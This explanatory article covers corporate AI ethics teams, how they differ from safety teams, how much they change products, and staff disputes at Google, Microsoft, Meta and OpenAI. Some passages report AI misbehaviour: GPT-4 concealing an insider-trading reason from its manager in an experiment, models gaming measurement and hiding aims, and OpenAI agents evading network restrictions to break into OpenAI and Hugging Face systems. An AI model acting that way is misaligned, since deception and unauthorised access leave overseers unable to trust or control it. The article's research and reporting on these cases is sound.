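# AI ethics teams inside large technology companies and their effect on AI safety

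## What are corporate AI ethics teams, and how do they differ from AI safety teams?

A corporate AI ethics team works to find, study or reduce the social harms of its employer's AI. Google, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta) and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, all set up such teams between 2016 and 2019, under names such as Ethical AI, Responsible AI and Responsible Innovation. These teams work on problems like bias, privacy and automated decisions that nobody can explain. AI safety teams, often in the same companies, focus on the risk that a very capable AI system will do severe damage or that people will lose control of it.

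### What each field studies

AI ethics is work on the harms and injustices of AI systems in use, including bias, opacity, surveillance and exploited labour. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) also includes deepfakes, intellectual property and the energy that AI systems consume. AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The term also refers to the community of researchers who do that work. The most severe risk they consider is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Much of their technical work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

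Häggström, a mathematician who has worked mostly on safety, thinks the fields differ mainly in emphasis, with grey areas in between. He also wants to drop the old labels of "near-term" for ethics and "long-term" for safety. The labels made some sense in 2020, when forecasters tended to put the critical breakthrough decades away, but by 2024 many were putting it less than ten years away.

The two fields have quite different ancestors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the possibility that machines more intelligent than people would bring catastrophe. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into an engineering agenda with five problems:

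- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what the score stands for;
- supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
- keeping its behaviour reliable in conditions unlike its training.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, heavily influenced AI safety. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the social study of how people make and use technology).

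These different origins lead researchers to explain the same failure differently. A safety researcher tends to suspect that the developers gave the system the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher tends to ask whose interests the objective served and whether the system is repeating an old inequity on a larger scale. They also prefer different remedies. Safety researchers use benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) and interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). Ethics researchers also measure models, but they put more weight on involving the people affected, on institutions and on regulation.

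Testing job recommendations for bias is a typical ethics task. Facebook built a tool for this called Fairness Flow, and first used it to check that its job recommendations did not favour some groups over others, according to Digital Watch's *Facebook outlines its work on preventing bias in AI*. *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (Kloumann and Tannen, 2021) explains that the tool compares a model's performance across groups, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. A model that is right 90% of the time overall could be right 95% of the time for four fifths of users and only 70% of the time for the rest. The tool also checks the human-labelled data from which a model learns. If engineers find a gap, they can broaden the training data, examine particular features or try a simpler or more complex model. Kloumann and Tannen, who were managers at Facebook, say that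 the tool only diagnoses problems, and that somebody still has to decide what fairness means for each product.

A typical safety task is testing whether a model deceives its overseers. Researchers put the model in a situation where an honest report would count against it, then compare what it did with what it told them. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4 ran a simulated trading portfolio, acted on an inside tip and then hid its reason for the trade from its manager. A sufficiently capable general model might behave better because someone is measuring it, a problem that mostly doesn't arise when testing a hiring model for bias. The extreme version is Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI conceals its aims until it is strong enough to act on them.

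### The four jobs of an ethics team

Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf, researchers at the institute Data & Society, interviewed people who do this work in Silicon Valley and called them "ethics owners". Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) records that their titles ranged from responsible AI lead to civil liberties lead, and that some headed policy, product or legal teams. Some were engineers, and others came from law, social science or the humanities. Their work varies as much as their titles, but it falls into four jobs, and a team may do one or all of them.

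Publishing research is the most visible work of corporate AI ethics teams. Google's Ethical AI team, under Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, studied the company's technology and advised colleagues on its use. In Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, team members said colleagues took up some of their suggestions and resisted or rebuffed several others. Gebru said one way around this was to publish a paper outside the company, let it gain traction, and wait for the attention to change things inside. Google still employs people to do such research, and the mission on Google Research's *Responsible AI* page is to develop methods and tools for building AI responsibly.

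Ethics staff may also review products. By December 2018 Google had a "responsible innovation team" that made initial assessments, a group of senior experts who advised, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. The system handled more than 100 reviews in roughly its first six months. Most projects passed, but Google modified some and held back a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition service for outside developers. Microsoft has a comparable process called Sensitive Uses review. It covers projects whose use or misuse could seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts over 1,900 submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them in the year to June 2026.

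AI ethics teams also write internal policy. At Microsoft, the main example is the Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements that teams must meet when they develop or deploy AI. The company issued the first version in 2019 and recently rebuilt it with contributions from more than 80 employees.

Finally, ethics staff represent the company to outsiders. Microsoft asks its Office of Responsible AI to help shape new laws, norms and standards, among other duties. Sometimes the work is closer to public relations. Google asked Gebru to represent it at a technology conference in 2019, and *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes how Facebook's communications staff arranged interviews with the head of its Responsible AI team.

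Only product review gives a team a direct say over whether a product ships. Policy work gives it an indirect say by setting the conditions that reviewers check. Researchers and spokespeople can only try to persuade the people who decide.

Ethics reviewers do not always have the final say. At Google in 2018, ethics staff made the first assessment, but executives made the most difficult decisions. At Microsoft, the early reviewers sat on Aether, an advisory committee that presented senior leaders with options for unresolved questions. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes the committee as a non-binding body without power to create or enforce policy. The Office of Responsible AI later took over the reviews and was given that power. Reviewers could have a real effect under either arrangement. According to the *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's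 website, their guidance led Microsoft to decline some customer deals and limit others, but this is an insider's account, since Horvitz co-founded and chaired the committee.

Bodies other than ethics teams may make the decisions about the most capable models. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's merged AI laboratory, approves model releases. In its filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment of a model if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

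### How the teams began, 2016 to 2019

Horvitz, who directed Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, founded Aether, an early AI ethics committee, in 2016. (Another Microsoft page gives the date as 2017, the committee's first year of work.) Google's Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked Mitchell to become their manager. One member later told Bloomberg that the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because of Google's generosity.

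DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics & Society on 3 October 2017. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) describes the unit's two aims as helping technologists put ethics into practice and helping society direct the effects of AI. DeepMind already had a separate safety team. The company's review of that year (DeepMind, 2017) mentioned the two teams separately and described the "technical safety team" as responsible for keeping future systems dependable and under meaningful human control.

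Facebook began forming ethics teams in 2018, under pressure after the public learned in March that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from the site. Hao writes that in the following months the chief technology officer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to start a team on the social impact of the company's algorithms. That team merged with a privacy team in 2020 to form Responsible AI. Meta also dates the launch of Fairness Flow to 2018. A separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people started the same year, and Fortune (2022) reported its end four years later.

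Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 and had its review structure running by December. Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, according to the office's head in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), although ITPro gives the year as 2018. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) says most technology companies began to engage actively with responsible AI work in 2018, which roughly fits these cases.

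### Why the labels blur

Companies now usually call their ethics work "responsible AI", and the term often covers safety testing too. Deng and colleagues included fairness, transparency, privacy, accessibility, ethics and safety under that heading when they searched for studies. Company practice is just as broad. Microsoft's internal testing platform has benchmarks for the fair representation of people, biology research capabilities and "non-compliant behaviors". Its Responsible AI Standard is designed to line up with Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has capability thresholds for weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy and loss of control.

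Google's report similarly covers child safety and medical information a few pages from research on misaligned AI systems that deceive their users. Google says its whole development process integrates safety, security and ethical considerations. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced new rules for severe risks, and DeepMind filed the post under "Responsibility & Safety".

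The word "safety" has also spread to work on harmful content. Google's "content safety" policies cover sexual and dangerous material, among other things. Microsoft's safety work on two recent image generators focused on explicit violence, nudity and child protection. People in these roles may well have "safety" in their job titles and never work on the problem of losing control of an AI system.

Changes in the technology are part of the explanation. In 2018 a reviewer could often take one model, its training data and one intended use, and ask who might be harmed. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants, write software and act on a user's behalf, and the company has to decide whether to release the model as a whole. It therefore makes sense to check for bias and for loss of control in the same process. Some of the research problems are also closely related. Roytburg and Miller pair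 transparency, an ethics concern, with interpretability, and accountability with the supervision of complex systems. However, ethics and safety researchers still mostly write papers with others in their own field.

This makes companies' staffing figures hard to interpret. In 2021 a Google spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI". Nobody could tell from that figure how many studied bias and how many, if any, studied loss of control.

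### Four ways ethics work could affect safety

Ethics teams can affect AI safety most directly through products and methods. A company that has learned to test models, document them and hold some back for the sake of fairness can use the same procedures against more severe risks. Microsoft has done something like this. Aether proposed the Sensitive Uses criteria in 2017 to protect people's rights and opportunities, and by 2026 more than 30% of Sensitive Uses cases concerned AI agents or other autonomous features. However, the procedures could fail to transfer, since a form that works for a hiring model may reveal few problems in a system that can detect when it is being tested.

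Ethics teams can also influence AI safety through law, though more slowly. They can give legislators evidence and workable standards, and the resulting rules on testing or disclosure may cover severe risks too. But they can also give their employer a reason to ask for no rules. Hao concluded that Facebook's team concentrated on bias because preventing it helped the company avoid proposed regulation that might hamper growth.

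Ethics work might also change how much credibility safety has with practitioners, the researchers and engineers who build AI systems. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument", the complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too unspecific for an engineer to act on. Poor ethics work would harm safety only if it also led practitioners to think less of safety researchers. The scoping argument does not establish that it does, and good ethics work could lead practitioners to think more of them.

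Finally, the two fields may compete for attention, money and staff. The "distraction argument" is that attention to one set of AI risks reduces attention to another. Ethicists usually make this argument against safety work, but by the same reasoning, ethics work would take attention away from safety. The argument assumes that resources are fixed. Häggström points out that interest in one field may make people care more about the consequences of AI in general, and so increase the resources for both.

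## How much do ethics teams change what their companies build?

Ethics teams change some products, but they seldom have the power to require changes. Usually they can measure a problem, and then someone on the product team decides whether to fix it. Nearly all the evidence comes from staff accounts, so nobody knows how many products changed because of an ethics team's review. The teams' influence matters for safety because a company can use its ethics procedures to address more severe risks only if those procedures work.

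### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues published the broadest review of the evidence in August 2026. They read 161 peer-reviewed studies, from 2019 to 2025, of people who build AI in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, where a researcher watches people work and asks them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of this kind, but their review is not flattering.

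Research has found progress mostly in routine practices. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias tended to do it after a public incident or because one colleague kept pushing. Studies from 2023 onwards describe in-house procedures for fairness testing and specialised jobs such as responsible AI engineer, ethics specialist and policy analyst. Teams now write down more about their data and models, and for some employees this documentation counts towards their performance targets. Practitioners barely knew free fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn before 2022, but many now use them and adapt them to their own work.

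Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing interviews with one group of people to later interviews with another, often at different companies. In a better-designed study in the review, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023, and they felt that the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is still evidence about attitudes, and a developer who cares about fairness can ship a biased model.

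The barriers have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people lack the knowledge or training to do this work well, which can lead to basic mistakes. In 2022, Deng and other researchers found practitioners trying to remove a model's sex bias by deleting the data on sex, which often fails because a model can infer sex from other data. Balayn, another of the reviewers, found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

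More than 120 papers also report too little support from the organisation. Responsible AI teams are understaffed and have to work within timelines and budgets that product teams set. The problem is worse at start-ups because many are struggling to survive. More than 100 papers report that the available tools and guidelines don't fit the work. In a survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, companies struggled to apply published guidelines because the guidelines weren't tied to particular stages of building a model. Most fairness toolkits check a model's predictions, although bias often enters much earlier, when people choose and label the data.

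These counts measure how often researchers run into a barrier, but not what share of companies has it or how many products are worse as a result.

### Why principles often fail to reach products

A company can have principles, ethics staff, tools and documentation and still build the same product it would have built without them. Sociologists call this decoupling, a gap between what an organisation announces and what its people do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a school where the principal announces a teaching policy but is never in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

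Sometimes a company promises fairness tests and the team skips them. In other cases the team runs the tests and files the results, but launches the product unchanged. Ali and colleagues expect AI ethics to be especially prone to this kind of empty compliance, because the success of ethics work is so hard to measure.

For the study, Sanna Ali interviewed 21 people who had worked on responsible AI and four who worked in machine learning without an ethics role. She found that most product teams were friendly to ethics staff, but senior leaders had given the staff little authority, so they had to persuade one product team after another to accept their help. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs". One worked out who had influence on a team before presenting any results to it. Another hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them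 make a better product.

This can work, but unevenly. One product gets a careful review while a similar one gets none, depending on who knows whom. A director at a large company told Ali that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because launches had their own reviews and fairness issues rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

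Launch dates were the biggest obstacle. Product teams often came to the ethics staff after training a model, when any serious change would mean a delay. Targets were another obstacle, because companies make decisions based on a few headline numbers, such as revenue or time spent on the site, and ethics work rarely improves them in a way that anyone can prove. One intern was assigned to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong. The same intern had three bosses in three months, which points to a third obstacle, constant reorganisation, which breaks some of the personal relationships that ethics staff depend on.

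Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, had found similar pressures four years earlier in interviews with 17 people, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Their name for most of these people, "ethics owners", comes from the business habit of "owning" a project. Metcalf and colleagues blame three beliefs that are common in Silicon Valley:

- **Meritocracy:** talented engineers are the best judges of what their products will do, so they can dismiss a harm as unrealistic.
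- **Technological solutionism:** every problem has a technical fix, so ethics turns into checklists and software packages that let people feel they have dealt with it.
- **Market fundamentalism:** the market rewards good products, so ethics must not cost much.

One of their interviewees said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". People who believe in technical fixes can miss some harms, because a test for faults will not find harm from a product that works exactly as intended. At a 2020 seminar reported by Stanford HAI, Moss pointed out that many of the most stubborn social harms come from such products.

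The two explanations are compatible, but Ali's is easier to test. A company could hold its reviews earlier, or add a fairness target to its main metrics, and see whether its products changed. It is much less clear how a company would give up its faith in markets.

### What persuades a product team

By 2023 some companies had moved beyond personal persuasion. Between February and July of that year, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 engineers, product managers and researchers who did applied ethics work at eight companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Half of the interviewees worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell software to businesses.

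The more mature teams had a release process with several checkpoints and named people who approved each stage. Product teams had to hand in risk assessments and test results. Some interviewees said senior leaders read these closely and asked whether a team had cherry-picked its data. Ethics teams had also built fairness metrics into the shared systems engineers use to compare two versions of a product on real users, so that a fairness score appeared next to the business figures.

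Yet these efforts did more to measure problems than to fix them. Measuring a problem requires little from a product team, while fixing it may mean dropping a feature or missing a deadline. One participant said of a fairness metric that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Many interviewees could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but admitted they knew little about how product teams then made decisions.

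Ahlawat and colleagues found that three things did get product teams to make changes. The most effective was the law, because executives stopped arguing if a lawyer called something a legal requirement. Appeals to product quality also worked, for instance when a language model's made-up answers or abusive language would put customers off. The third was a crisis. During elections or after bad press, ethics staff could impose changes they would normally have to beg for. Some of these changes lasted, including one engineer's emergency measure for handling sensitive content, which became a permanent project.

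Problems outside these categories usually went unfixed. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near future and a fix would clearly hurt the product, there was virtually no way to get it done. The term "minimum viable ethics" describes this pattern and is a play on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

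Some ethics staff think it is right that they can't overrule the product team. Several saw their job as supplying good information, and one said that product managers should make the final decision because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This view has some merit because an ethics team with a veto might block too much, but a product manager whose targets depend on the launch isn't neutral either.

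### One product, from idea to launch

Suppose a software company wants to sell landlords a tool that reads rental applications and scores the applicants. Most of the steps in this example follow what staff described in the two interview studies from 2023.

An ethics team has to know about a product before it can change it. A few companies require an impact assessment while a product is still an idea. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article about Ali's research, explains that if the assessment identifies a sensitive use, such as bail or sentencing, the ethics team could then be involved from start to finish. Most of Ali's interviewees described no such formal process. Without one, product managers have to think to consult the ethics team, and may not know it exists. When Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology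 firms, six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

Suppose the ethics team does find out three months before the launch. Its analysts want to know whether the tool marks down applicants of some races. The company doesn't record race, so they use postcode and language as rough substitutes, as some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had done. They also need to test the tool as landlords will see it, but the product team has little reason to spend time arranging that. One real ethics worker had to write scripts to scrape a product's output.

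The analysts find that applicants from certain postcodes score lower than others with the same income and payment history. They ask the product team to remove postcodes from the model, relabel the training data, and drop a feature that writes a short verdict on each applicant's character. The product manager controls the engineers' time and the budget, and so can refuse any of these requests. An engineer may also ask how close the scores have to be, such as whether 80% is good enough or 85%. Often the ethics team has no answer, since there may be no legal standard.

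The launch is now three weeks away. Relabelling the data would take too long, so the two teams postpone it to a later release. For the character verdicts, the product manager offers to block certain words, which is quick but doesn't change the model. (One company introduced a blocklist before public demonstrations, and it broke some of the company's other systems.) The teams may also compromise. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about a case in which ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system.

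If the ethics team still objects, it can ask a senior manager to overrule the product manager and delay the launch, although Stanford HAI reports that managers sometimes turned down such requests. Going to a lawyer is more likely to succeed. Housing discrimination is illegal in the United States, so a lawyer may well insist on removing the postcodes. If the lawyer sees no legal problem with the character verdicts, the company will probably ship them.

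A compulsory review changes the bargaining, because the product manager needs someone's approval and can't just wait for the launch date. But it doesn't guarantee a different result. One applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined a major project three months before it was due to ship and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

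### What interviews cannot show

These accounts depend on what staff remember and choose to report. An ethics worker may take credit for a change that the lawyers would have demanded anyway, or resent a refusal that the product manager had good reasons for. The people who make the decisions hardly appear in these accounts. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to take part, though those with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk.

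Interviews could also make ethics teams look weaker than they are. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. If an ethics team talks its colleagues out of a bad idea in the first week, there is no product to study or scandal to report.

Observing people at work avoids some of this. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI stands for responsible AI), researchers sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions at one organisation. They had come to improve its templates and checklists, but found that practitioners' reluctance to engage with them was the more pressing problem. An interviewer who asked only about the tools could have missed that. The researchers warn against generalising from this single organisation.

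The biggest gap in the research is that hardly anyone has compared similar products made with and without an ethics team's involvement. Knowing what a team achieves would require such comparisons. A few may exist outside the 161 studies, because Deng and colleagues excluded papers that evaluated tools without studying the people who use them. Still, Ahlawat and colleagues also list research on cause and effect as work that remains to be done.

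Comparing reviewed products with unreviewed ones could mislead, because companies tend to send their riskiest products for review, and these might look worse than the rest even if every review helped. Some companies began with an optional review and later made it compulsory, and comparing their releases before and after the switch would be more informative. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a company could, on its own, count how often managers approve an update that exceeds a limit for bias.

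### Do safety teams face the same problem?

Researchers know much less about safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed concern older kinds of machine learning, such as predictive models. They call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different pressures. For now, the evidence is a few people's testimony and some arguments about how the companies work.

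The most direct testimony comes from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems more capable than people and left the company in 2024. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts his public statement that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had not kept pace with its product and capabilities teams. Ali's interviewees made much the same complaint about ethics. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of whether insurers could help regulate AI companies, cites similar press reports, including a July 2024 Washington Post article in which employees said that OpenAI had "failed" the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. These accounts are good evidence that safety staff can lose out to product teams, but weak evidence of how often they do, because they come from people who were unhappy with their employer and much of the testimony concerns one company.

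There are two reasons to expect the problem to be worse for safety. Severe risks are even harder to quantify than bias. A fairness team can show that a model treats some of today's users worse than others, but a safety researcher may be warning about something that has never happened. A company may also lose more by delaying. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that each AI company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A software company would lose far less by holding back a rental tool for three months.

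Safety teams have other advantages over ethics teams. Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies with NASA before the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers and managers there followed their risk procedures, yet gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. But NASA had a clear idea of which risks were intolerable, such as loss of life, while technology companies did not. Some companies now have limits for severe risks, such as Microsoft's capability thresholds. The ethics team reviewing the rental tool would have no such definite limit to cite.

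Safety also has more vocal support from company leaders. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress on the most capable models, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. That support should help, but many people agreed with ethics staff too, and it did little good because the staff lacked the authority to stop a launch.

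Rosenbacke and colleagues are mainly concerned with who has that authority. They want each company to name a person who can stop the training or release of a model, rather than just advise against it. They write that outside evaluators at most laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish their findings, but can't stop anything. Their argument is about institutions, and they did not interview safety staff about how often they are overruled.

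Giving safety teams authority would not solve every problem. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. This happened without a product manager overruling them, and even a safety team with a full veto would have had no reason to use it until somebody understood the problem.

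The successes of ethics teams may be a rough guide to which safety work companies accept. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, so it should meet little resistance. Research into whether a model is hiding its aims doesn't make the product easier to sell, and probably depends more on laws, thresholds and the memory of incidents like the one at OpenAI.

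Companies could answer part of this question by publishing better numbers. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. They also want to know whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop a system. Microsoft's count of Sensitive Uses submissions doesn't measure how many products the reviewers changed.

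## What happens when ethics or safety staff clash with their employer?

The employer usually wins. In the best-known disputes since 2020, staff have resigned or lost their jobs, or the company has broken up their team. Until 2023 this happened mostly to ethics staff, but since then it has happened to safety staff too. Companies usually say that someone broke the rules, or that specialists do better work inside other teams. Staff tend to suspect that the company wanted fewer people obstructing its products.

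### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The dispute that made corporate AI ethics famous was about a research paper. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues. The paper is about large language models, which now power chatbots and which Google was already using in its search engine. It warned that training these models takes a lot of energy, and that text from the internet over-represents people who already dominate it. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a language model, which strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The paper warned that people read the fluent result and assume that something understood it.

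Google asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Gebru wanted to know who had objected and why. She set conditions for removing her name and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused them. On 2 December 2020 Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and cited an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its diversity efforts. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

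Dean's criticisms may have been fair, but missing citations are normally a reason to revise a paper rather than withdraw it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

Mitchell protested and reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. The paper came out in March and listed Mitchell as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google kept the Ethical AI team and put it under a new executive.

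### Cuts to ethics teams, 2022 to 2024

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees a week later. The layoffs included nearly all of the ethics team under Rumman Chowdhury, which had published evidence of bias in Twitter's own image-cropping software. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Because the cuts were so deep, he need not have had anything against the team in particular, though he evidently didn't think it essential.

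Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the rules that the Office of Responsible AI wrote. It had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven, and in March 2023 Microsoft laid off the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the 2022 meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice-president, announced the reorganisation. Montgomery said that the company's top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He also said that the team's work would not disappear but was moving into product teams. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and told Platformer that it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work across the company.

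Meta, which had already closed its Responsible Innovation team, broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported. Most members joined the group building generative AI products. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI.

A few weeks later, Google split up its own Responsible Innovation team, which had made the first assessments under the company's AI Principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a news report from early 2024, puts the team's size at about 30 people. Google transferred 90% of the team to trust and safety, a department within global affairs that fights abuse of Google's services. Nobody appears to have lost their job, but the team's founder, Jen Gennai, had suddenly left her post as director that month.

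### OpenAI's teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling highly capable AI, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. OpenAI closed the team the same week and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

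Leike said his team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities. OpenAI's leaders replied that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releasing more capable models, and that a delay would be fine (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). This was a promise about future launches and did not address Leike's complaint about computing power.

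Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and gave up equity so that he could criticise it. He later told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. He said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Gebru had made a similar complaint about Google.

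In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the episode with earlier ones at Meta, Google and Twitter, which had hired idealistic people to build safeguards.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team early in the year and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. In July it brought its safety and research teams closer together, saying that safety staff needed a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left during this reorganisation. Achiam also announced that month that he was leaving after nearly nine years, and said there was no single reason.

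Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July too, less than a year after joining from Meta. Her work covered how people interact with AI systems and whether machines could be conscious. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026), she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement, though OpenAI says several teams do ethics work as part of developing its models. Amanda Caswell cautions in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* that nobody has shown that the departures of Bakalar, Heidecke and Achiam share a cause.

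OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still exists. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to the head of safety.

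In both accounts, senior specialists are in charge of separate risks. The accounts differ mainly over whether that arrangement is still a Preparedness team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, stayed to work on self-improving AI.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, about two months after the reported end of the Preparedness team and a few weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most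 advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began with a September article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. According to a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with an outside safety researcher to disappear. A week later, the report says, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

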